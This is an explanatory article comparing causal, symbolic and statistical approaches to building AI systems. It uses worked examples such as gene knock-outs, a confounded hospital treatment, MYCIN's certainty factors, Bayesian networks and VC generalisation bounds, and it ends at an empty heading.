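# Causal, statistical and symbolic approaches to building AI systems

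## Predicting what will happen and predicting what an action will change

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things for which people need intelligence. Researchers have taken three broad approaches. In symbolic AI, people write down symbols and explicit rules, and a program applies the rules to the symbols, as early theorem-proving and chess programs did. In statistical learning, a program fits a function or a probability distribution to recorded examples and uses it to predict new cases. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 was an early example, and most of today's AI systems learn this way. The third approach uses models of cause and effect to work out what an action would change. *From statistical to causal learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) surveys all three and argues that some of the hard open problems of machine learning are fundamentally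 problems about causes.

In symbolic AI, people write the rules, while in statistical learning, a program extracts them from data. Statistical learning and causal modelling are harder to tell apart because both use probabilities and often the same data. The difference is that statistical learning predicts what will happen if nobody interferes, and causal modelling predicts what an action will change.

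### Two genes and a trait

Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), in *Elements of Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference with a simplified example from genetics. A biologist has measured the activity of gene A and the size of some trait in many organisms. The two rise and fall together, and a straight line fits the points well. If a new organism has a gene A activity of about 6, its trait will very probably lie between 12 and 16. The biologist has also measured the activity of gene B and found exactly the same pattern. The two genes are equally useful for this kind of prediction, and it does not matter why they track the trait.

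Now suppose the laboratory knocks out one of the genes, which sets its activity to zero. Gene A is a cause of the trait, so knocking it out makes the trait drop sharply, and the line fitted to the old data may give the right value at zero. Gene B has no effect on the trait, but a third gene, C, affects both. After gene B is knocked out, the trait therefore stays in its usual range, and the fitted line's prediction is badly wrong. The biologist could not have discovered this difference by taking more measurements of the same kind, because the joint distribution of activity and trait is identical for genes A and B. Peters and colleagues conclude that someone who refuses to use any causal concepts has to answer "I do not know" when asked about the knock-out.

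The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. Questions about association concern what one variable indicates about another, such as what trait to expect in an organism whose gene A has an activity of 6. Questions about intervention concern what happens if someone sets a variable from outside, as in the knock-out. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, this organism had an activity of 6 and a trait of 14, so what would its trait have been if the gene had been silent? Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, match the levels to seeing, doing and imagining, and prove that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at the level above.

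Associations carry some causal information. According to a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, if two variables are statistically dependent, then one causes the other or a third variable, called a confounder, causes both. For example, countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per head. Neither plausibly causes the other, so Schölkopf and von Kügelgen suggest wealth as the confounder. Peters and colleagues list several exceptions to the principle, including dependences that arise from how the cases were selected or from searching thousands of pairs of variables until one happens to match. Even where the principle holds, passive observation of only two variables cannot show which explanation is true without further assumptions. With more variables or stronger assumptions, it is sometimes possible to learn part of the causal structure from data.

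### Graphs, equations and the do-operator

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects. The graph for gene A has one arrow, from A to the trait. The graph for gene B has two, from C to B and from C to the trait. None of the graphs here contain loops, so nothing causes itself, even indirectly.

A structural causal model (SCM) adds equations to the graph, one for each variable:

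Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here PAᵢ is the set of direct causes of Xᵢ (its "parents" in the graph), fᵢ is a function, and Uᵢ is a noise term that covers everything the model leaves out. The sign := assigns the value of the right-hand side to the variable on the left, as in a computer program, so one may not rearrange the equation to make the effect produce the cause. Modellers usually also assume that the noise terms are independent of one another, which amounts to assuming no hidden confounders.

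Each equation, with its noise, describes the mechanism that produces one variable from its direct causes. A causal graphical model is less detailed. It keeps the graph but replaces each equation with the probability distribution of the variable given its direct causes, P(Xᵢ | PAᵢ). Multiplying these distributions together gives the joint distribution of all the variables, which a statistical learner tries to estimate.

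An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation alone. In the graph, this deletes the arrows that point into X. For gene B the equations are

C := U₁, B := f(C, U₂), trait := g(C, U₃)

and do(B = 0) changes the middle one to B := 0. The trait's equation does not contain B, so the trait stays as it was. For gene A the trait's equation is trait := h(A, U), and do(A = 0) puts a zero into h.

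Bareinboim and colleagues use two dice to show how much seeing and doing can differ. Someone rolls the dice and records their sum and their difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show a one, so the difference must be 0. But if the person reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the dice don't change, and the probability of a difference of 0 remains 1/6. In symbols, P(difference = 0 | sum = 2) is 1, while P(difference = 0 | do(sum = 2)) is 1/6.

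This definition depends on two assumptions. The first is that the remaining equations stay the same when someone intervenes. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call this autonomy, and it is an empirical claim that can be false. The second is that "setting X to x" has a definite meaning. Wang and colleagues mention the effect of obesity on heart disease as a standard case where it does not. A person can lose weight through diet, exercise, surgery or illness, and there is no reason to expect all of these to be equally good for the heart.

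### A treatment that looks harmful

Consider a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. Severe patients recover with probability 0.5 if treated and 0.4 if not; for mild patients the figures are 0.9 and 0.8. The hospital's records then look like this:

| Patients | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
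|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (0.50) | 100 | 40 (0.40) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (0.90) | 400 | 320 (0.80) |
| All | 500 | 290 (0.58) | 500 | 360 (0.72) |

Treatment raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points in both severity groups, yet treated patients as a whole recover less often than untreated ones (0.58 against 0.72). Severity is a confounder because it makes treatment more likely and recovery less likely. The treated group therefore contains far more patients who were severely ill before treatment.

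To find out what would happen if the hospital treated everybody, start from the model. Severity S has only noise as its input, treatment T depends on S, and recovery R depends on both S and T. The intervention do(T = treat) replaces the doctors' decision rule with a constant and leaves the other two equations in place. The population is therefore still half severe and half mild, and each group recovers at its own treated rate:

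P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

P(recovery | do(not treat)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60

So the treatment helps, by ten points. The general rule is the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(t)) = Σ P(z) P(y | t, z), summed over the values z of the confounder Z

The formula for the ordinary conditional probability, P(y | t) = Σ P(z | t) P(y | t, z), differs only in its weights. Severe cases make up 80% of treated patients, compared with 50% of the population, so the conditional probability is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58.

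An administrator who knows only that a patient received the treatment should expect recovery with probability 0.58. That number is wrong only for someone deciding whom to treat. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2025) defines the effect of T on Y as confounded whenever P(y | t) differs from P(y | do(t)), as it does here. The paper's example is aspirin. People with worse headaches take more of it, so headaches can last longer among people who took a higher dose. In the paper's model, this happens even if aspirin does nothing.

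The reversal also occurs in real data. *Causal Confirmation Measures* reanalyses a comparison of two kidney stone treatments with overall success rates of 0.78 and 0.83. The treatment with the lower overall rate was better for both small and large stones, and its overall rate is the higher one after adjustment for stone size.

Adjusting for a measured variable is not always right. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the share of confirmed cases that ended in death was lower in Italy than in China in every age group but higher in Italy overall, because Italy's confirmed patients were much older. This is the same arithmetic pattern as in the hospital example. But Schölkopf and von Kügelgen treat age as a step on the causal path from country to death, since the country influences how old its patients are. To estimate the total effect of country on fatality, one should then compare the overall rates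 without adjusting for age, provided there are no hidden confounders. One needs a causal graph as well as the numbers to tell whether to adjust.

Given the graph, Z must block every non-causal route by which treatment and outcome could be associated. It must not include variables on the causal route or the effects of those variables. Adjusting for a common effect of two variables can create an association between them where none existed. The data must also have overlap, meaning both treated and untreated patients at each value of Z. If the doctors had treated every severe patient, the records would contain no untreated severe patients from whom to estimate the 0.4. A randomised trial avoids most of these problems because a coin toss assigns the treatment. This actually removes the arrow from severity to treatment, so a plain comparison of the two arms would give 0.70 and 0.60 on average.

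Confounding can make a treatment look better or worse than it is. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not, even though giving the drug to everyone would result in 25% surviving and giving it to nobody would result in 40%. Doctors prescribe the drug mostly when they see a certain symptom, which appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease.

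Using a prediction to decide whom to treat can harm patients even when the prediction is accurate. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show this with a hypothetical cancer centre. The centre wants to cut back on palliative radiotherapy, which has side effects, and decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers train a model on past records to predict six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the new policy withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped. These patients now die even sooner, the gap between the two groups widens, and the model separates survivors from non-survivors at least as well as before.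 A hospital that monitored only this kind of accuracy would count the deployment as a success. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, if a model is well calibrated (its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) both before and after doctors begin to act on it, then acting on it made no difference to outcomes.

### What would have happened

Answering a counterfactual question requires more than knowing an intervention's average effect across a population. Wang and colleagues repeat an example in which someone is offered $10,000 for correctly calling a coin toss, calls heads, and loses. Choosing heads over tails makes no difference to the average winnings, but because this toss landed tails, calling tails would have won $10,000.

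With an SCM, the calculation takes three steps. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give a small example in which Y := 3X + U, where U is noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose we observe X = 2 and Y = 6.5 and want to know what Y would have been if X had been 1.

1. Use the observation to work out the noise (the textbooks call this abduction). Since 6.5 = 3 × 2 + U, U was 0.5.
2. Change the model to fit the supposition (action). Replace the equation for X with X := 1.
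3. Compute the result, keeping the noise from step 1 (prediction). Y = 3 × 1 + 0.5 = 3.5.

The interventional question is what Y will be if someone sets X to 1 in a fresh case. Nothing is known about the noise in that case beyond its distribution, so Y follows a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1. The counterfactual value is 0.5 higher than this mean because it includes the noise inferred from the observed case.

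Counterfactuals rest on assumptions that no experiment can fully check. Statisticians often write a patient's two possible results as potential outcomes, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without, and only one of them happens. If a large randomised trial confirmed every recovery rate in the hospital example, those rates would fit a treatment that rescues 10 patients in every 100 and harms none. They would fit equally well a treatment that rescues 35 and harms 25, where the harmed are people who would have recovered without it. A full set of equations would show which is true, but the trial would not, so some statisticians regard counterfactuals as problematic or even unscientific.

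It is also debatable whether the noise should stay the same in step 3. Mlodozeniec and colleagues imagine a friend who took some aspirin before an exam and wonders whether a larger dose would have worked. If the noise stands for her weight and general health, it carries over, but if it stands for small manufacturing differences between tablets, there is little reason to suppose that another tablet would have had the same flaw. The standard SCM definition carries over all the noise, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider needlessly strict.

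### What each kind of model is good for

Most statistical learning theory assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every case, in training and in use, comes independently from one unchanging distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is used. An image classifier that has seen cows mainly on grass may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Peters (2018), in *Causality*, asks what happens to a self-driving car's detection of pedestrians if green jackets come into fashion a few years after the car leaves the factory.

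An intervention itself causes distribution shift. If the hospital begins to treat every patient, the recovery rate among treated patients rises from 0.58 to 0.70, and a predictor trained on the old records without information on severity will underestimate the new rate by twelve percentage points. Only the doctors' decision rule has changed, while the illness and the treatment work as before. A model that represents these mechanisms separately can be updated by replacing only the decision rule.

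Schölkopf and von Kügelgen summarize the strengths of different models in a table from the earlier textbook. A physical model here is usually a set of differential equations. They put a question mark where the answer is not a clear yes or no.

| Can the model ... | Physical | Structural causal | Causal graphical | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| predict new i.i.d. cases? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
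| predict after a distribution shift or an intervention? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| answer counterfactual questions? | yes | yes | no | no |
| give insight into the physics? | yes | ? | ? | no |
| be learned from data? | ? | ? | ? | yes |

Statistical models have the weakest entries in every row but the last, where they are the only ones with an unqualified yes for learning from data. This explains much of why they dominate in practice. The "yes" entries for causal models hold only if the model is correct. An SCM with a wrong arrow will give precise but wrong answers about interventions.

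The column for statistical models is also open to dispute, because it depends on what "statistical" means. Pearl has long maintained that causal questions require adding the do-operator to the language of probability. Mlodozeniec and colleagues disagree. One can write down a single joint distribution over two hospitals, the actual one and one where everyone receives treatment, and state what they share: the same mix of severity, and the same chance of recovery given severity and treatment. Ordinary probability then yields the 0.70 without special notation. This is mathematically correct, and they grant that do(X = x) is a convenient shorthand for such a pair of models. But the statement about what the two hospitals share is a causal assumption, and a program that only fits the distribution of the actual hospital's records does not include it. Here, "statistical learning" means only fitting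 such a distribution, so the "no" under intervention still holds.

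## The case for symbols and rules written by people

In the hospital example, someone had already chosen to reason about severity, treatment and recovery. Symbolic AI starts from named concepts like these, and people also write the rules that connect them.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (1975) gave this position its best-known form in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They define a physical symbol system as a machine that stores symbols (physical patterns), combines them into larger expressions, and runs processes that create, change, copy and delete those expressions. An expression designates an object if the machine can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. An expression can also designate a process, which the machine can then carry out. General-purpose computers come very close to meeting this definition.

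Newell and Simon hypothesise that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that people could organise a large enough symbol system to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, humans included, will prove on analysis to be a symbol system. Newell and Simon treat this as an empirical claim that could be false. As evidence for sufficiency, they cite the growing range of tasks that programs could handle. Chess programs, for example, had gone in ten or fifteen years from barely playing legally to competing with serious amateurs. As evidence for necessity, they cite psychologists' success in modelling human problem solving as symbol manipulation. They add that nobody had proposed a specific rival theory. That was a fair point in 1975, but trained neural networks have since become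 one.

The hypothesis does not specify who writes the rules. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen use "symbol–rule hypothesis" for the bolder view that programs and rules designed by humans should be enough to generate intelligence.

Proving theorems was a natural early test, since logic already consists of symbols and exact rules. In 1956 Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Newell and Simon describe any problem as a test for recognising solutions and a generator of candidates. Testing a proof is easy, because the program only has to check that each step follows from the rules. Generating one is hard, because the possible steps multiply at every stage, so a program with limited time has to try promising ones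 first. Newell and Simon call this heuristic search, and they think such a program's intelligence lies in choosing well what to do next.

### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

Expert systems applied this approach to professional knowledge. Programmers interviewed a specialist, wrote down the specialist's rules, and let a general program combine them. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis and grew to about 500 rules. A consultation in van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* uses these three, slightly simplified here:

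- **RULE090:** If the infection and the organism's identity are known, and the organism is associated with significant disease, then it requires therapy (1.0).
- **RULE032:** If the culture came from a normally sterile source and the organism is not a contaminant, then it is associated with significant disease (0.9).
- **RULE039:** If the culture is of blood, the organism is gram-positive (it holds a purple stain), and the laboratory added the enzyme penicillinase to the culture, then the organism is a contaminant (0.4).

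MYCIN works backwards from its goal of finding out whether any organism requires therapy. RULE090 could establish that an organism does, but only if the organism is associated with significant disease. RULE032 could establish that association, but only if the organism is not a contaminant, so MYCIN turns to RULE039 to check for contamination. The program already has the site of the culture and the result of the stain, so it prompts the doctor to enter whether the laboratory added penicillinase. A "yes" gives some evidence of contamination, which counts against treatment. If the answer is "no", RULE039 does not apply, and MYCIN has to use other rules to determine whether the organism is a contaminant. If the doctor types WHY instead of answering, MYCIN displays RULE039 and the conditions it has already confirmed. Typing WHY a second time displays RULE032, and typing it a third time displays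 RULE090.

The number after each rule is a certainty factor, which runs from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* explains the arithmetic with a rule whose factor is 0.8. Under this rule, an organism is classified in a family of gut bacteria if it is gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic. If these three findings have certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, MYCIN multiplies the lowest by the rule's factor, which gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If another rule supports the same conclusion with certainty 0.5, the combined certainty is 0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74.

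### What written rules offer

The best argument for rules is that logical inference is exact. Heckerman points out in *The Certainty-Factor Model* that anyone who knows two lines are parallel can conclude that they do not intersect, no matter how they learned the lines are parallel or what else they know. A chain of a thousand such inferences is therefore as reliable as a single one.

Logical rules combine freely. A rule about "the organism" applies to every organism in every patient, including patients with combinations of findings that nobody has seen before. When MYCIN's programmers added a rule, the system listed it under the quantity it could help establish. The program could then chain it with any other relevant rule without anyone specifying how the two fitted together.

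People can also read and correct knowledge written as rules. When a user asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus, it displayed the rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and the condition that had failed, which was that the organism be round. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, the medical experts could examine and criticise the rules without difficulty. This only worked for knowledge that was in rules. MYCIN could not justify its choices of drug in the same way when the procedure for choosing them was still ordinary program code.

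Finally, a system built on written rules needs few examples or none. One sentence from a specialist can cover every future patient, while a statistical learner would need many records to find the same regularity. When MYCIN got a case wrong, an expert could write a new rule from that one case. The specialist, however, may have needed years of seeing patients to learn the rule.

### Why written rules lost ground

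Extracting the rules was slow. MYCIN's builders drew them out of doctors piece by piece while discussing difficult patients. They found it useless to ask doctors for everything they knew, because doctors were not used to dissecting their own reasoning. In *Engines of Evidence*, Pearl (2016) recalls that an expert had to spend two or three weeks explaining the job to a programmer.

The resulting systems were also brittle. MYCIN made no inferences beyond those in its rules, so a value stayed unknown if no rule applied and the doctor could not supply it. Pearl says that adding rules meant undoing old ones, and that a change in hospital procedure could force a rewrite. He also told Communications of the ACM that it was hard to tell which rule had caused a wrong answer. Van Melle is more positive, saying that programmers could add or delete single rules without drastically affecting MYCIN's overall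 performance. Both accounts may be right, because editing one rule is much easier than foreseeing how hundreds of uncertain rules will interact afterwards.

Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. But things that most animals can do, such as recognising objects and moving around, turned out to be harder to program than chess or theorem proving, which is known as Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. People can state the rules of chess but not the rules they use to recognise a bishop. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a person moved the pieces for it because, as Schölkopf and von Kügelgen note, the computer could neither recognise nor move them.

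MYCIN had a similar gap. Its rules referred to rod-shaped bacteria, but someone had to look through a microscope and report that the organism was rod-shaped. People had also chosen the 65 properties that the program could consider in 1975, and it could not add another itself. Newell and Simon acknowledged that research had yet to explain how a system sets up its own representation of a new problem. Learning suitable variables from raw data remains a research problem.

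### From certainty factors to Bayesian networks

Most medical rules are uncertain, and uncertain rules do not combine the way logical ones do. Heckerman and Horvitz show this in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* with three jars of jelly beans. One jar contains a white bean and a black one, another has two white beans, and the third has two black ones. You pick a jar at random and draw beans one at a time, putting each one back. If your first bean is black, the probability that you have the mixed jar is still one third. If you draw a black bean after a white one, you certainly have the mixed jar. The rule "if black, then mixed jar" should have a strength of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, but MYCIN's scheme allows only one number per rule.

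The same problem arises when an effect has several possible causes. In Heckerman's version of a well-known example, two neighbours phone Mr Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is sounding. Rules lead from each call to the alarm and from the alarm to a burglary, and together they give a certainty factor of 0.94 for a burglary. Holmes then hears on the radio about an earthquake, which can also trigger the alarm. He should now be more confident that the alarm sounded but less confident that there was a burglary, since the earthquake would explain the alarm. But the rule from alarm to burglary applies however the evidence for the alarm arose, so the certainty factor for a burglary rises to 0.99.

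Adding a rule that earthquakes count against burglaries would not fix this, because if nobody had phoned, news of an earthquake should not change how likely Holmes thinks a burglary is. To get every case right, the programmer would need a separate rule for every combination of evidence.

Many researchers had turned to certainty factors because they thought probability was impractical. A full table of probabilities grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the simplifying assumptions that made it manageable were often wrong. Pearl (1985), in *Bayesian Networks*, put forward an alternative. A Bayesian network is a graph without loops in which each variable has a small table of probabilities, one set for each combination of values of the variables with arrows into it. A missing arrow is a claim of independence. In Heckerman's network for Holmes, burglary and earthquake both have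 arrows to the alarm, the alarm has an arrow to each call, and the earthquake has an arrow to the newscast. This takes 12 probabilities, compared with 63 for a full table over the six variables. Applying the ordinary rules of probability to Heckerman's numbers gives:

| Evidence | Probability that the alarm sounded | Probability of a burglary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.01% |
| Newscast only | 12% | 0.01% |
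| Both calls | 17% | 0.16% |
| Both calls and newscast | 73% | 0.06% |

The newscast makes the alarm more likely. It also makes a burglary less likely if the neighbours have called, but doesn't change the probability of a burglary if they haven't. No one had to write a rule for any of these cases.

These results can be compared directly with MYCIN's, because Heckerman shows that a positive certainty factor corresponds to (λ − 1)/λ, where λ is the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds. The two calls multiply the odds of a burglary by about 16, which corresponds to a factor of 0.94, the same value the rules gave. With the newscast added, λ falls to about 5.9 and the correct factor is 0.83, but the rules give 0.99. The method therefore works for simple chains of evidence but fails when causes compete. *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 1985) shows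 that the method assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, and that the rules form a tree. Both conditions rarely hold in practice.

Experts also find the numbers in a Bayesian network easier to supply. Doctors prefer to estimate how often a disease produces a symptom, which is a fairly stable property of the disease. How strongly the symptom points to the disease also depends on how common that disease is and how common the other diseases that cause the symptom are. MYCIN's rules had to run from symptom to disease because the program used them in that direction. Pearl complains that such systems modelled the experts rather than the disease. If a car maker changes the fuel pump, an engineer can replace the part of the network that describes the pump and keep the rest.

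This is close to the idea of separate mechanisms in a causal model, but the arrows in a Bayesian network need not represent causes. Heckerman notes that one could draw the arrow from the newscast to the earthquake. With suitable tables, the probabilities would be the same, and inferences from evidence would still be correct. But anyone who treated that arrow as causal would conclude that faking a newscast makes an earthquake more likely. Pearl moved from probabilistic reasoning to causality. Modern causal models grew out of Bayesian networks by making the arrows stand for causes and representing an intervention on a variable by deleting the arrows into it.

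### Learned search and symbolic checking

Exact symbolic rules are still widely used in computing, including in compilers, databases and the tools that verify chip designs. They have also become important to AI in mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. One was the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved.

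AlphaProof works in Lean, a language in which people or programs can write theorems and proofs as exact symbolic expressions. People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. A neural network trained on millions of other statements then proposed the steps of each proof. A small program at the core of Lean checks every step against fixed logical rules and rejects any proof with a gap. In Newell and Simon's terms, the learned model was the generator and Lean was the test. In 2026, learned models found proofs of major mathematical results, and Lean verified the proofs.

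Supporters of neurosymbolic AI want AI systems in general to combine learned and symbolic parts. A learned model can produce good guesses where nobody knows how to write rules, but any of its guesses may be wrong. If each step of an argument independently has a 99% chance of being right, a 100-step argument has only about a 37% chance of being right throughout. A symbolic checker can catch bad steps so that the model can try again. Symbolic programs can also do part of the reasoning. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024), a language model proposes extra points and lines for a geometry problem, and a symbolic engine deduces what follows from them.

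Critics reply that the symbolic part is then just a tool, like an accountant's calculator, and that the intelligence lies in the learned part. Newell and Simon's own account of heuristic search supports this, because a learned model chose which steps AlphaProof should try, without rules written by people. That is strong evidence against the symbol–rule hypothesis, but its implications for the physical symbol system hypothesis are less clear. Language models read and write symbols, but whether the numerical patterns inside them also count as symbols is disputed.

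Lean allows a mathematician to accept a proof without trusting the model that found it. But it certifies only the statement written in Lean, so people still need to check that this statement means what they intended. No comparable checker exists for most of the questions that MYCIN dealt with, such as whether a particular patient needs an antibiotic.

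## The case for learning statistical patterns from data

MYCIN's builders had to get each rule from a doctor. A statistical learner learns its rules from examples, such as photographs labelled with the animal they show, and may learn some that nobody could have written down. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen point out that animals acquired both their concepts and their rules in a similar way, through evolution and learning.

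### From the perceptron to language models

Rosenblatt's perceptron multiplied each input by a weight, added up the results, and chose between two classes depending on whether the total passed a threshold. Whenever it got a training example wrong, it shifted the weights towards the right answer. Rosenblatt predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and instantly translate speech, and neural networks now do both. But a single perceptron can only divide its inputs with a straight line, or with a flat surface if there are more than two inputs. If one class occupies two opposite corners of a square and the other occupies the remaining two, no choice of weights separates them. Networks with several layers can separate them, but researchers had no widely used way to train such networks until the 1980s.

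Speech recognition was among the first fields in which learning beat hand-written knowledge. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Some entrants built in human knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of unseen states, each with its own probabilities for the sound it produces and the state that follows. The statistical methods won. Around 1990, researchers at IBM applied statistical methods to translation. Their program used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French, to estimate which words correspond to each other.

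In the 1990s many researchers turned to support vector machines. Like a perceptron, a support vector machine divides the examples with a flat surface, but it uses the surface that lies farthest from the nearest examples on either side. In 2012 a many-layered neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. It had learned its visual features from 1.2 million labelled photographs, while the other entries relied mostly on features that people had designed.

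Large language models learn to predict the next word or word fragment in huge collections of text, so the text itself supplies the right answers. Developers then train them further on examples of good responses and, through reinforcement learning, on tasks where better results earn a higher reward.

### How well a learned rule will do on new cases

A model can fit its training examples and still fail on new ones. Leibniz observed that if you shake ink onto a sheet of paper, you can always find an equation whose curve passes through the spots, so finding one is not evidence that the spots follow a rule. Statistical learning theory describes the conditions under which a model that fits its training examples well is also likely to predict new ones well.

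Suppose a learner has m examples, each with an input x and one of two classes y. The goal is to find a rule f with low risk R(f), the probability that f will misclassify a new case. The learner can't compute this risk because it depends on an unknown distribution p(x, y), but it can compute the empirical risk R_emp(f), the share of training examples that f misclassifies. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the rule with the lowest empirical risk from some class of rules.

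This is safe only if the class is not too flexible. If a class of rules could have fitted any labels, a good fit is no evidence of a real pattern. A rule that maps names to telephone numbers, for example, has to memorise every entry and will be useless for the next name. The usual measure of flexibility, or capacity, is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but they can never do this for four points, so their VC dimension is 3. A perceptron with d inputs has VC dimension d + 1.

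Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the standard bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule f in a class with VC dimension h satisfies

R(f) ≤ R_emp(f) + √[ (h(ln(2m/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / m ]

Take a perceptron with 10 inputs, so h = 11, and train it on m = 10,000 examples. For 95% confidence, δ = 0.05. Then ln(2m/h) + 1 is about 8.51 and ln(4/δ) is about 4.38, so the numerator is about 97.9. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives 0.099. If the trained perceptron gets 5% of its examples wrong, it should get at most about 15% of new cases wrong. The bound covers every rule in the class at once, so it still holds when the learner picks its rule after seeing the data. Here is the square-root term for some other cases:

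| Inputs | Capacity h | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 0.099 | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.633 | 0.093 |

More data therefore makes it possible to learn more complex rules. But the number of inputs can be a poor guide to capacity, because requiring a wide gap between the classes can keep capacity far below that number. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, describes a support vector machine that read handwritten digits from a 16 × 16 grid of pixels. It also used products of up to four pixels, which gave it more than 180 million inputs. It was trained on only 7,291 images, yet it misread just 4.1% of new digits.

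The theory explains much less about modern neural networks. The 2012 ImageNet network had about 60 million weights, and at that capacity the bound on the error rate is above 1, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. In practice, developers hold back some examples and test the finished rule on them. With 10,000 held-back examples, it follows from a standard inequality that the true error is at most 0.012 above the measured error, with 95% confidence, whatever the rule's capacity.

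### Where the i.i.d. assumption enters

Both guarantees require independent examples. Ten thousand frames from one film of a field contain much less information than ten thousand unrelated photographs, although m is the same.

They also need future cases to come from p, the distribution that produced the examples, because R(f) is an average over p. Suppose a rule labels a photograph "cow" whenever it contains grass, and this is wrong for only 2% of a large collection. The bound correctly implies that the rule will do well on new photographs from the same sources. But the rule will miss every cow photographed on a beach without grass. Beach photographs come from a different distribution, q, and the bound puts no limit on the error under q, even with a billion more examples from p. Any conclusion about the error under q requires an assumption about what p and q have in common.

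### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman had worked for thirteen years as a consultant, on problems such as forecasting smog and detecting chlorine in chemical compounds, and thought statisticians were too attached to theories of how their data arose. He pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs into outputs. He estimated that 98% of statisticians assumed a formula for the inside of the box, such as a linear equation plus noise, and drew conclusions from its fitted parameters. The other 2% treated the inside as unknown and looked for any algorithm that predicted the outputs well for cases not used to fit it.

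Conclusions drawn from a fitted formula apply to nature only if the formula is roughly right. Breiman found that the usual checks often miss a bad formula. In simulated data with seven inputs, standard tests did not reject a linear formula until the true relationship was extremely nonlinear. Many formulas may also fit about equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of thirty, and many of the resulting equations will have nearly the same error but lead to different conclusions about which variables are important.

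Breiman preferred to judge models by their predictions. One of his data sets covered 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died. Predicting that everyone survives is wrong for 20.6% of them. Logistic regression, a standard method in medicine, was wrong for 17.4%, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many partly random decision trees, was wrong for 12.3%. Variables 7 and 11 ranked as the most important in the regression, but 12 and 17 ranked highest in the forest. Using either 12 or 17 alone gave an error of only 14.3%. He concluded that a more accurate model also gives more reliable information about the mechanism behind the data.

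This seems right for associations but not for causes. Variables 12 and 17 were so closely correlated that either could replace the other, so a doctor choosing which to change would have the same problem as the biologist with genes A and B.

In a published reply, the statistician David Cox raised the related problem that people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as how many fewer cancers there would be if American doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Breiman agreed that such predictions are hazardous without some understanding of the underlying process. When another commentator pointed out that conditions change, Breiman answered that one should build the model from data gathered in the new conditions. Those data only exist after the change has happened, so people can't use this method to decide whether to make the change.

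Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, accepts much of Breiman's case. Once a causal model has determined which quantities to estimate, an uninterpretable algorithm can estimate them. In the hospital example, the causal graph shows that we need recovery rates at each level of severity, and estimating those rates is an ordinary prediction problem.

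### The Bitter Lesson

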